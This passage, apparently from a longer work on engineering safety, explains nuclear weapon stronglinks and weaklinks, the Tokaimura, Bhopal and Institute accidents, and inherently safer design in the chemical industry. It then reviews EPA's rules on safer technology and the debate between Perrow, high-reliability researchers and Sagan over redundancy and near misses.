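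Sandia chose to use separate hardware for safety and use control, and put the work in separate parts of the laboratory, even though both kinds of device interrupt the arming circuit. The reason Stevens gives is that the two need to close the circuit at different times. The safety device should keep it broken until the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, while the use-control lock should open soon after a valid order arrives, so that the weapon is ready. A combined device that opened early would leave the bomb unprotected on the flight to its target, and one that opened late would leave commanders unsure whether the weapon would work.

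The issue came up again after Palomares, when an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller asked for a mechanical safety device inside the bomb. The Livermore weapons laboratory offered a design that would have mixed the two functions. Jack Howard of Sandia wrote to Teller in March 1967 and urged careful thought before anyone abandoned the separation.

### Stronglinks and weaklinks

In 1968 Sandia set up a group to find out how weapon parts behaved in accidents. Weaver describes the results as shocking even to the engineers. In fires, circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group filled a "burned board room" with damaged parts to show managers and visiting officials. Since nobody could list every possible accident, the engineers stopped trying to predict how ordinary parts would fail and looked for a design that would respond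 predictably to almost any accident. They called this design enhanced nuclear detonation safety, and the US Department of Defense handbook summarizes it in four principles.

The first, isolation, puts the parts essential to a detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, including lightning. A completely closed barrier would also keep out the crew's signals, so the barrier needs a gateway called a stronglink, a switch that normally blocks the path and is built to survive severe shock, heat and voltage.

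Incompatibility limits which signals can open the gateway. At Goldsboro, the last switch would have responded to ordinary electric current, which is plentiful on an aircraft. A stronglink responds only to one complex pattern of pulses, which its designers have compared with natural signals to make sure that lightning or static will not reproduce it. If the wrong pattern arrives, the stronglink locks in the safe position. Modern weapons have two stronglinks. The pattern for one represents human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it. The other receives its pattern only when sensors detect that the weapon is following its proper flight path.

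But any barrier will melt or rupture if a fire is hot enough. Inoperability deals with this through the weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate. It fails at a fairly low level of heat or damage, and should do so well before the stronglink or the barrier gives way. Safeguards usually benefit from being far apart, but designers try to put the weaklink and stronglink side by side so that the same fire reaches both and they fail in a known order.

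Independence is the reason for having two stronglinks of different kinds, with different patterns. A flaw that disables one should leave the other working.

### One in a million from two parts in a thousand

Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set the numerical requirements in 1968, and the handbook still uses essentially the same ones. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

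- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions;
- one in a million for each accident or other abnormal exposure.

Walske also required that if the ordinary explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million.

For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons that each serve for ten years, the first limit allows a total risk of about one in a million per year. The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so an air force can no longer meet it by arguing that its bombers seldom crash. This was an important change because some agencies had been counting the rarity of accidents towards their safety figures.

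Nobody could establish such a figure by experiment. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in a million times, engineers would need about three million trials without a failure. For one in a thousand, about 3,000 are enough. Drell and colleagues reasoned from the more modest figure. Analysis and tests gave confidence that one stronglink would protect a warhead to better than one in a thousand over a very broad range of accidents. The requirement was one in a million, so a weapon needed two:

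1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The sum assumes that the two stronglinks are independent, which Weaver warns gets harder to achieve as a design gets more complex. A modest connection between the two is enough to break the requirement:

| If the first stronglink fails, chance that the second fails too | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
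| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

The weaklink matters most in an intense fire, the obvious cause that could defeat both stronglinks at once. Without the weaklink, the two would be likely to fail together, and multiplying their separate failure probabilities would understate the risk.

Multiplying probabilities can also hide a weak estimate. Stevens describes a case from about 1967 in which an explosion that began at one particular point in a weapon had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. That looked far too high, but the chance of an explosion starting at exactly that point was perhaps another 1 in 1,000, which brought the product to one in a million. Stevens thought this showed a basic weakness of such calculations, which tend not to carry the errors in each term through to the result. If the second figure was a guess and was ten times too low, so was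 the product. Walske's wording ruled out counting the second figure, because the limit applies wherever the explosion starts.

Drell and colleagues acknowledged that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that weapons met the limits. Weaver, writing as a Sandia engineer, is more confident that a properly built system meets them whatever the accident, because its parts are passive and fail in known ways. That is a good reason to prefer the design, but one in a million is better read as a target that rules out any weapon relying on one switch than as a measurement.

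Sandia had the new system by 1972 and it entered the stockpile in 1977, but only 52% of weapons had it in 1990, and many still relied on older switches. Refits were expensive, the armed forces worried about reliability, and the old designs looked adequate because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. The congressional panel wanted officials to have to show that a weapon was safe, rather than wait for evidence that it was unsafe.

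The new equipment did not always give full protection. The first bomb to have it, the B61-5, was carried on alert for NATO by some ageing F-4 aircraft, which had no equipment to send the special signal in flight. According to Stevens, the Air Force chose to keep these bombs on alert with one of their two safety features not working. By Drell's arithmetic, that leaves about a one in a thousand chance of a nuclear detonation per accident. If sixty such weapons went through serious accidents, the chance of at least one detonation would be about 6%, compared with about 1 in 17,000 if both stronglinks worked independently.

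### Double contingency and the Tokaimura accident

Uranium and plutonium are also dangerous before they go into a weapon or a reactor. If too much comes together under the wrong conditions, a chain reaction can start by itself, which is called a criticality accident. The radiation can kill people nearby, although the material does not explode like a nuclear bomb. A factory cannot put a stronglink around a liquid that workers have to move between vessels, so it relies heavily on limits built into the process.

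The American standard for this work recommends the double contingency principle. Designers should arrange a process so that at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in conditions must occur before a criticality accident is possible. Changes that happen on an ordinary shift don't count as unlikely, and two changes with the same cause don't count as independent. Concurrent changes must be present together, so staff can restore the full protection by correcting the first one, provided they notice it, as with the idle switch at Buncefield.

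The principle resembles the rule of two stronglinks, but applying it means counting unlikely events instead of multiplying their probabilities. This makes it much easier to use in a factory, where nobody knows the probability that a worker will overfill a tank. But somebody still has to judge which events are unlikely, and that judgement can go out of date even if the equipment stays the same.

On 30 September 1999 a chain reaction began in a tank at JCO's fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan. The plant's licence limited how much uranium workers could process at a time. Over several years JCO had departed from the licensed procedure to save time, and it had written some of its shortcuts into an internal manual without the regulator's approval. That day three workers went beyond the manual and put more uranium solution than the limit allowed into a tank that was safe only within the limit. The chain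 reaction took about 20 hours to stop. Two of the three workers died, and the authorities told about 310,000 people to stay indoors.

Overfilling the tank was unlikely on paper because someone would have to break a rule, but working around the rules had become normal at the plant. The second safeguard was not independent of the first. The plant had other equipment whose shape would have kept the same solution safe, but it was slower and more awkward to use. The workers wanted to finish sooner, so they gave up both the safe shape and the quantity limit in one decision. Three people were present, more than enough to satisfy a two-person rule, but they had received little training in criticality and none recognised the danger.

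## Flixborough, Bhopal and the reduction of chemical inventories since 1974

The quantity limit at Tokaimura was a rule, and workers broke it by pouring in more solution. More than twenty years earlier, chemical engineers had begun to argue for a limit that nobody could break, by keeping too little hazardous material on a site for any mistake to become a catastrophe. The idea grew out of a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, that killed 28 people and injured 36.

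### "What you don't have, can't leak"

The main cause at Flixborough was a badly engineered bypass, but Murphy and Ackroyd note in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that other features of the plant made the consequences much worse. The plant held a large inventory of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, above its normal boiling point, so much of any leak would vaporise at once. The control room was also too close to the process. Changing any of these features would have made the disaster smaller, although none of them caused the leak.

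Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company ICI, drew the general lesson in a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a review of an American pesticide plant, Kletz challenged the practice of storing large quantities of flammable or toxic material at factories. He also questioned whether processes needed such high temperatures and pressures. He wanted companies to remove hazards where they could, instead of adding safety systems and procedures to control them.

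Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. They say "safer" and not "safe" because the term is a comparison between two processes with respect to a particular hazard. A process that is inherently safer against poisoning may be worse for fire. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body founded after Bhopal, sorts the approach into four strategies:

| Strategy | What it means | Example |
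|---|---|---|
| Minimize | Keep and process the smallest feasible quantity | Make a toxic ingredient only as fast as the next step uses it |
| Substitute | Use a less hazardous material or reaction | Replace a flammable solvent with water |
| Moderate | Dilute or cool the material, use milder conditions, or build far from people | Handle a solid as pellets instead of a fine powder that could explode as dust |
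| Simplify | Remove unnecessary complexity | Feed a vessel by gravity, so that there is no pump to leak |

When engineers cannot remove a hazard, they turn to other kinds of safeguard, in a standard order of preference. At a petrol tank like the one at Buncefield, the order would be roughly as follows:

1. Inherent: store less petrol.
2. Passive: build a wall around the tank to hold a spill. Nothing has to move or switch on for it to work.
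3. Active: fit a switch that senses a high level and closes the inlet valve. Safety instrumented systems, which are shutdown equipment separate from the main controls, belong here.
4. Procedural: train the supervisor to stop the filling in time.

The order reflects how much has to work in an emergency. The wall only has to be intact, while the switch needs a working sensor and valve, and the procedure needs an attentive person with accurate information. A plant needs all four kinds of safeguard, and engineers sometimes disagree about how to classify one. For example, some would call a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction inherently safer, while others would call it passive because the dangerous pressure still builds up inside.

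The National Research Council gives a more important reason for putting inherent measures first. Any good safeguard can make the worst accident less likely, but a smaller inventory also makes that accident smaller, because it limits how much can be released even if every other safeguard fails.

Kletz was thinking about leaks and fires, so applying his argument to a failed controller is an analogy, but a close one, because no controller can release more than the site holds, however it fails. A small tank limits what any controller can release more reliably than a procedure for keeping a large tank a quarter full, because anyone who can change the procedure can fill the large tank.

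### Bhopal, December 1984

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate (MIC) escaped from a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide India Limited in Bhopal. MIC is a highly toxic liquid that evaporates readily, and its vapour stays near the ground. The National Research Council puts the release at more than 40 tons and the immediate deaths at close to 3,800. The highest estimates are that 100,000 to 200,000 people later suffered serious illness, disability or early death.

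Water had got into a storage tank and was reacting with the MIC. An operator reportedly noticed a small leak and rising pressure at about eleven o'clock, and a safety valve opened shortly after midnight. The plant had four systems that should have slowed the reaction or dealt with the vapour:

- Refrigeration would have kept the tank cold, but the plant had moved it to another area.
- A scrubber should have neutralised at least some of the vapour, but it was not running. Its contents were warm the next morning, so it may have destroyed a little.
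- A flare tower should have burned off the rest, but it was out of service because of a corroded pipe.
- A water curtain around the plant was too small for a release of this size, and it too had corroded.

The four systems used different equipment and worked in different ways, so an engineer reading the plans might have thought they were independent. They failed together because the same management had let all of them decline. As at Buncefield, much of the protection had been lost before the night of the accident. Investigators also found reduced staffing, high turnover and a poor response to problems that inspections had identified.

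The Bhopal plant also stored too much hazardous material. MIC was an intermediate, a substance that a plant makes in one step and consumes in the next. The plant was not making MIC at the time, but a large stock remained in the tanks while the equipment that protected it was shut down. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* lists the storage of this intermediate among the root causes, as a failure to apply inherently safer design. It also lists the failure to assess the risk of holding so much MIC while parts of the plant were out of use.

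Before the Bhopal disaster, the American company DuPont bought MIC in bulk from Union Carbide to make a pesticide of its own. Union Carbide curtailed these shipments after the disaster. Because DuPont could no longer buy MIC, it developed a process that made the chemical and turned it into the finished pesticide almost at once. According to the National Research Council, DuPont had this process by June 1985, so the earlier bulk purchases look more like a convenience than a technical necessity. Other MIC pesticides may not have been as easy to switch. With the same four systems broken, a plant using this kind of process would have released only the small amount of MIC in its pipes and reactors.

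### The Institute plant keeps its stock

Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, had a design similar to Bhopal's and had made methyl isocyanate (MIC) since 1966. After Bhopal, the company shut its MIC unit for several months and spent $5 million on safety equipment, including equipment to destroy MIC in an emergency, but it continued to store the chemical in bulk. In August 1985, other chemicals leaked from the plant and sent 136 people to local hospitals. The leak helped persuade Congress to pass a law on emergency planning the following year.

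The next owner, the French company Rhône-Poulenc, bought the business in 1986 and looked seriously for a way to store less MIC. In December 1989 it estimated that if each pesticide unit made its own MIC, the site would hold 150 pounds for one product, 300 for another and at most 300 for a third. The site later kept up to 200,000 pounds, more than 250 times the three estimates combined. Two years after the estimate, Rhône-Poulenc designed a new MIC plant based on this approach but never built it.

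According to the National Research Council, the owners decided that limits of technology, product purity and cost ruled out the alternatives to the existing process. In 1989 Rhône-Poulenc also considered using DuPont's process to make MIC at its site in Woodbine, Georgia. It expected a long development period and feared that less pure MIC could make a poorer pesticide. The existing process also produced much less wastewater than the alternatives, which protected the local rivers, but it exposed people living nearby to a higher risk of a toxic cloud.

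Rhône-Poulenc spent $50 million in 1993 on better safeguards around the MIC and other toxic chemicals. By 1994 the plant had an emergency tank to receive MIC from a leaking vessel, a scrubber, a flare tower, automatic isolation valves, leak alarms and a double-walled underground tank. In the plant's risk management plan, the company also promised "strictly enforced inventory limits". It listed these under procedures, which was accurate because the tanks could hold more than the limits allowed.

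The stock let the MIC unit run steadily while demand rose and fell. The pesticide units used between 5,000 and 100,000 pounds of MIC a day, depending on the season, and 200,000 pounds covered about ten days of normal production or three busy days. Bayer, which owned the plant by 2002, studied the question again that year and concluded that reducing the inventory "appears feasible, but costly".

Some of the methyl isocyanate (MIC) was kept above ground in a "day tank". The company made MIC on one side of the site, and some of the pesticide units were on the other, so each night workers sent MIC through 2,500 feet of pipe to the tank, which stood near those units. The National Research Council puts the tank's normal contents at about 37,000 pounds (17 tonnes), while ICIS's *Bayer to shut controversial US methyl isocyanate unit in 2012* (2011), an article in the chemical trade press, gives about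 40,000 pounds. In August 1993 an explosion in a nearby pesticide unit killed a worker, but the day tank stayed in the same place.

### The 2008 explosion and the end of production

On 28 August 2008 Bayer was restarting the same pesticide operation after a long outage, during which it had upgraded the process control system. A chemical reaction ran out of control and burst a waste-treatment vessel, killing two employees. Debris hit the steel mat shielding the day tank, which stood about 70 feet away, but did not damage the tank.

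Murphy and Ackroyd credit the shield, which the plant had installed because a risk assessment had identified the risk of an explosion and fire nearby. They count it as a success for inherently safer design, but by the usual ranking it was a passive barrier around a hazard that the plant had chosen to keep. The protection was also incomplete, since the US Chemical Safety Board found that debris could have struck a vent pipe and released MIC. Members of Congress warned that a strike on the tank might have caused damage comparable to Bhopal's. That comparison was pessimistic, though not absurd, as the tank held less than half the amount that had escaped at Bhopal.

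A year later Bayer announced a $25 million plan to cut its maximum MIC storage by 80%. The plan would eliminate the day tank and the nightly transfer, and store the remaining MIC in new underground tanks. The reduction had looked costly in 2002, but Bayer now adopted it, partly because it needed less MIC. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided to ban one of the pesticides in March 2009, and Bayer was dropping all but two of those it made with MIC. If the cut started from 200,000 pounds, about 40,000 pounds would have remained. That is roughly half the amount released at Bhopal, so the site would still have depended heavily on its other safeguards.

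Bayer eventually removed the whole stock. In 2010 it agreed with EPA to phase out one of the two remaining pesticides, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop making both in 2012, after a final period of production. Local residents sued in February to keep MIC production from restarting until regulators had inspected the plant, and a court granted a preliminary injunction. On 18 March Bayer said it would not resume MIC production because it no longer expected to restart in time for the 2011 growing season.

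The Chemical Safety Board had already asked the National Research Council to review the alternatives. The council's 2012 report found that Bayer and the earlier owners had made real efforts to reduce the risk, but had never systematically assessed inherently safer processes. Whether anyone raised such processes in a safety review depended on what the person leading it knew. The panel found no single process that was best on every count.

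Institute is therefore a mixed example for Kletz's argument. Engineers had known for two decades how the site might operate with a few hundred pounds of MIC, and a chemical plant in Texas was already using up its MIC moments after making it. But the owners of Institute gave up the stock because pesticide regulation, falling profits and a lawsuit had made it unnecessary, not because of a safety analysis.

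### What a smaller store costs

A common objection to smaller tanks is that they need more deliveries. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant that reduces its storage and has to switch from rail cars to lorries, which carry about a tenth as much. Suppose the plant used to receive ten rail cars a year and now receives a hundred lorries, and every trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spilling the whole load. It can now expect a spill every 100 years instead of every 1,000, but each spill is a tenth of the size. The average loss is the same, and the largest possible loss is much smaller.

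That still may not be an improvement. A lorry may pass more homes than a train, and a spill on a road happens where nobody expects it. A factory has leak detectors and staff who know its few chemicals well, whereas a public fire crew might have to deal with any of hundreds. The objection is strongest for materials a site has to buy, and much weaker for an intermediate like MIC at Institute, which the plant made itself and could in principle have made more slowly.

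For such intermediates, a better objection is that smaller inventories can cause more start-ups. With little stock between two units, a stoppage in one soon stops the other, and both then have to restart. Bayer predicted in a 2002 study that limiting the MIC inventory would lead to more shutdowns and start-ups of the MIC unit. The 2008 explosion happened during a start-up, so the concern had some basis. The 1993 modifications had reduced the problem by allowing the MIC unit to run at lower rates, so it could follow demand more closely without stopping.

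A small stock also leaves less time to correct a fault. With ten days' supply, engineers can repair a broken unit while the rest of the plant keeps running. With only minutes of supply, the control system must continuously match production to use, and an error interrupts production almost at once. Reducing the inventory can therefore make a plant more dependent on its controller for everyday operation, while limiting how much harm the controller can do. This is usually a good trade for a stockpile that could cause mass harm, because frequent small interruptions reveal faults that a large reserve would hide.

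Risk can also move to another site. When Union Carbide curtailed its MIC shipments after Bhopal, another customer, FMC, built its own pesticide units at Institute, next to the supply. This removed a danger from the railways and roads but put more hazardous equipment on the site with the largest stock. In 1996, another pesticide company inspected a manufacturer in Taiwan that made MIC in batches and kept none overnight, in line with Kletz's advice, but lacked leak alarms and double-walled pipes. Its small inventory limited the worst case for the neighbours, but a much smaller leak could still have hurt its workers.

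People can also reasonably disagree about which risk to reduce. The National Research Council gives the example of an owner who might accept a small risk of a toxic spill to avoid a much larger risk of a fire that would wreck the factory, while the neighbours might prefer the greater fire risk. Employees could be somewhere in between, since they would lose their jobs if the factory burned down. Published scoring systems for inherent safety tend to hide these choices in fixed weights, so the panel wanted companies to state their preferences openly and compare the options using decision analysis.

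### The American rule on safer technology

In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to give EPA the power to regulate chemical accidents. The resulting Risk Management Program covers about 11,500 sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed substance. For its first two decades, the program did not require owners to consider using a safer process or keeping less material.

EPA introduced such a requirement in 2017, withdrew it in 2019 and brought back a stronger version in 2024. Under the 2024 rule, refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in the programme's strictest tier must analyse safer technologies and alternatives. A smaller group must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable and adopt at least one protective measure. This group is made up of plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrofluoric acid for alkylation, and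 plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard review. They can choose an inherent or passive measure, or a combination of active and procedural measures that gives equal protection, so the rule does not force any plant to reduce its stock of chemicals.

In February 2026, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposed to drop all of this for existing processes. Only new processes in the strictest tier would need the analysis, though in every industry rather than just two. This makes some engineering sense, since a company can change a process most cheaply before it builds the plant, but most of the existing stockpiles are at plants already built.

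Reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and EPA takes this as a sign that most sites already manage their risks well. It also argues that owners know their own plants best, that changing a process can introduce new hazards, and that inspectors can demand safer technology from individual sites after an accident. The agency says it has no data showing that the requirement would prevent accidents.

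Opponents read the record differently. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts more than 2,800 incidents at covered sites since 2004, with 113 deaths and $6.74 billion in property damage. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people rose nearly 50% "in recent years". This rise does not necessarily contradict EPA's figures, because harmful accidents can become more common while accidents as a whole become rarer, and the two counts may cover different sites.

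EPA also points out that most accidents with effects beyond the fence happened at sites outside the group with the heaviest duties. That group had 91 of the 335 such accidents between 2014 and 2023, or 27%, but it contains only 662 sites, about 6% of the total. Its rate per site was about six times that of the rest, partly because a site can be placed in the group for having had a recent accident. EPA does not break its figures down by how much each site stores, so they cannot show whether larger inventories go with more or worse accidents.

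The evidence from states with similar rules is also limited. In 2019 EPA found that accident rates in places with such requirements were no better than the national rate. In 2022 it decided that New Jersey, the main example, had too few accidents in the relevant industries to support a conclusion, with between zero and two a year. The later judgement was sounder. If the state would normally have had ten accidents in ten years and its rule prevented three, nobody could have detected the benefit, because chance alone commonly moves a count of ten by about three in either direction.

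EPA's strongest argument is cost. The analysis, the practicability assessment and the resulting changes would cost about $209 million a year across the 662 sites. Accidents at those sites cost an average of $278 million a year, excluding some damage that EPA could not price. The rule would have to prevent about three-quarters of those losses to pay for itself, which is a lot to expect of any safety rule.

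This calculation uses ten ordinary years, which provide very little information about the risk of a disaster like Bhopal. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million or more. At that value, 3,800 deaths would count as at least $38 billion, and the rule would cover its cost if it averted one such disaster about every 180 years. Nobody knows whether it would, but a test of a rule meant to shrink the worst case needs to include that case, which a count of recent accidents leaves out.

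EPA's treatment of hydrofluoric acid has a similar weakness. The agency found that six of the 43 refineries that use the acid for alkylation were responsible for 89% of the group's accident costs, and it inferred that most were managing the risk effectively. That may be true, but when serious accidents are rare and very expensive, a few unlucky sites will account for most of the cost in any decade, even if all the sites are equally dangerous. The agency's claims about the cost of the alternatives, which can reach $900 million for one refinery, are better supported.

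Evaluations cost much less than the changes that may follow from them. EPA estimates that the initial evaluations under the 2024 rule cost $18.5 million a year, and that those it would still require for new processes would cost $8.8 million. Dropping the requirement for existing plants would therefore save about $10 million a year, out of total savings of at least about $235 million. At Institute, successive owners were not required to make a systematic evaluation, and none did. The low cost and the experience at Institute make the evaluation requirement the part of the 2024 rule with the best case for being kept, whether or not the duty to make changes survives.

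The proposal drew about 31,000 comments. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year and advised companies to keep complying with the existing one (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). In late September Earthjustice still described the change as a proposal. Unless EPA finalizes the change, plants have until 10 May 2027 to meet the 2024 requirements on safer technology.

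## Doubts about redundancy and concentration, from the 1980s

Trevor Kletz wanted smaller stocks because chemicals leak and burn. The American sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), gave similar advice for a more pessimistic reason. He thought that serious accidents would eventually happen in some plants however many safeguards engineers added, and that some of the safeguards would help cause them.

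### Complexity and coupling

Perrow began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow recounts that four things failed. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a new safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of them. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the reactor core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not taken a fresh look at the problem.

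Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of systems. A system is interactively complex if failures in different parts can combine in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. This is more likely when parts sit close together, when one component serves several purposes, or when operators have to work from indirect measurements. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack. Its steps follow a fixed order, nobody can pause them, and a failed part has few substitutes, so a failure in one part soon spreads to others.

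| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple (linear) interactions** | Assembly line: a fault is obvious and the other stations can wait | Dam: a fault is easy to understand but hard to stop |
| **Complex interactions** | University: surprises are common, but another teacher can take the class | Nuclear power plant: faults combine unexpectedly and spread fast |

Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from the design of the system, even if it is very rare. He put chemical plants and weapon systems in the same class as nuclear plants.

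Engineers usually respond to a failure by adding a backup or an alarm, which can itself fail and affect other parts. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added there for extra safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system contributed to the disaster.

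Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling requires central command, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires local command, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. In an accident at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980, local and central command disagreed, each for a sensible reason. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, describes the accident in *On the Brink*, his review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. A repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced a Titan II missile, and fuel sprayed out. The local commander wanted to open the silo and vent the vapour, but senior officers at headquarters overruled him because an explosion with the hatch open might throw out the warhead. The vapour exploded anyway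 and killed a mechanic, and the warhead landed 200 yards away without detonating.

The theory applies to fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. Perrow himself concluded that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Buncefield, Taum Sauk and Tokaimura seem similar. Most accidents involving large stockpiles have been ordinary, preventable failures, and a well-maintained extra barrier still protects well against these.

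### The reply from high-reliability researchers

Another group of researchers, the high-reliability school, objected that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) reproduces Sagan's table of the disagreement. The high-reliability school holds that an organisation can prevent accidents if its leaders put safety first, its crews train constantly and respond flexibly, and everyone learns from mistakes, and that duplication can then make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Perrow's side answers that safety always competes with other goals, that organisations cover up their errors, and that people cannot train for accidents nobody has imagined.

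Aircraft carriers were the best-known example. In a study that Remembered Sky reposts in part, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts argued that such organisations need redundancy, either two units that do the same job or two whose jobs overlap. A chief petty officer on the flight deck told them that the system couldn't work on paper, and that crews kept trying until they found out how to make it work.

Dulac and colleagues reject much of this. Roberts had called an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. Almost any surviving organisation would pass that test. The organisations chosen as examples were also not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere.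 These organisations may be safe largely because they have the slack that Perrow recommended.

Dulac and colleagues also think that Perrow gave up too early, because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a process or separate its parts, and none of these adds complexity. This criticism is a little unfair, since Perrow recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled, or scaling them back. They disagree mainly about whether such changes are an alternative to giving up the technology or come close to giving it up.

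### Near misses in the American arsenal

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories against the record of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, lists many of them and follows Sagan's account where sources disagree.

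On the night of 24 November 1961, every line between the headquarters of the bomber force and NORAD, the air-defence command, went dead at the same time. The lines were supposed to be independent, so the only explanations seemed to be an attack or an extraordinary coincidence. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. All the lines ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 flying near the early-warning base at Thule, in Greenland, reached the base by radio and reported that nothing had happened.

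By 1968 a patrolling B-52 was one of three links with Thule, along with a direct radio link and an automatic alarm for nuclear explosions. The bomber that crashed near the base that January was on airborne alert. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, both radio links would have gone silent and the alarm would have reported a detonation, as commanders would have expected in a Soviet attack. The crash could therefore have caused a much more convincing false alarm than the one in 1961, which a similar flight had cleared up.

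The Cuban missile crisis produced several false alarms in a few days. At an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, a guard mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and signalled fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer in a car stopped them on the runway. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they reported that a missile would hit Florida within minutes. Overlapping radars that should have revealed the error were not working. This case fits Perrow's description best, because the tape and the satellite were each harmless and became dangerous only by coinciding.

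None of these events led to a war, and an optimist can reasonably say that the backups and the people worked. Sagan's evidence shows that supposedly independent channels shared parts, and that the good record depended on people noticing errors in time. It does not establish that disaster was likely. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of twenty incidents had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving them all was 82%. At 1 in 10,000 each, it would have been 99.8%. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Sagan wanted those who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe to prove it rather than cite "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

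### When extra guards reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways.

The first is a shared failure introduced by the extra component itself. An aircraft needs a spare engine in case one stops, but any engine can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose an engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal fire, and the aircraft can fly on one engine. With a single engine, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 1 in 1,000. With two it falls to about 1 in 48,000, but with four it rises to about 1 in 25,000, because more engines can catch fire.

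An extra guard who is disloyal adds danger, as the burning engine does. In 1984, after death threats, officials posted extra guards at the home of the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, to protect her from outside attackers. Two of her guards killed her that October, one a long-standing favourite and the other a recent addition. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

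The second is shirking, in which people leave the checking to one another, as happened when the Air Force misplaced six missiles in 2007. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, adds the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down.

Third, managers who feel safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. In Norman's example, engineers fit a second limit detector to a machine, and the operators start running it past the first limit because they expect the second detector to catch any problem.

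Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had measured how strong these effects are. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard lowers it by a fixed percentage of what remains, such as 15% or 5%. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is as follows.

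| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all of the assumptions, but they lead to different conclusions about nearly everything beyond that. Bunn also pointed out that guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so a larger force could make each guard more effective. He proposed testing this in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold.

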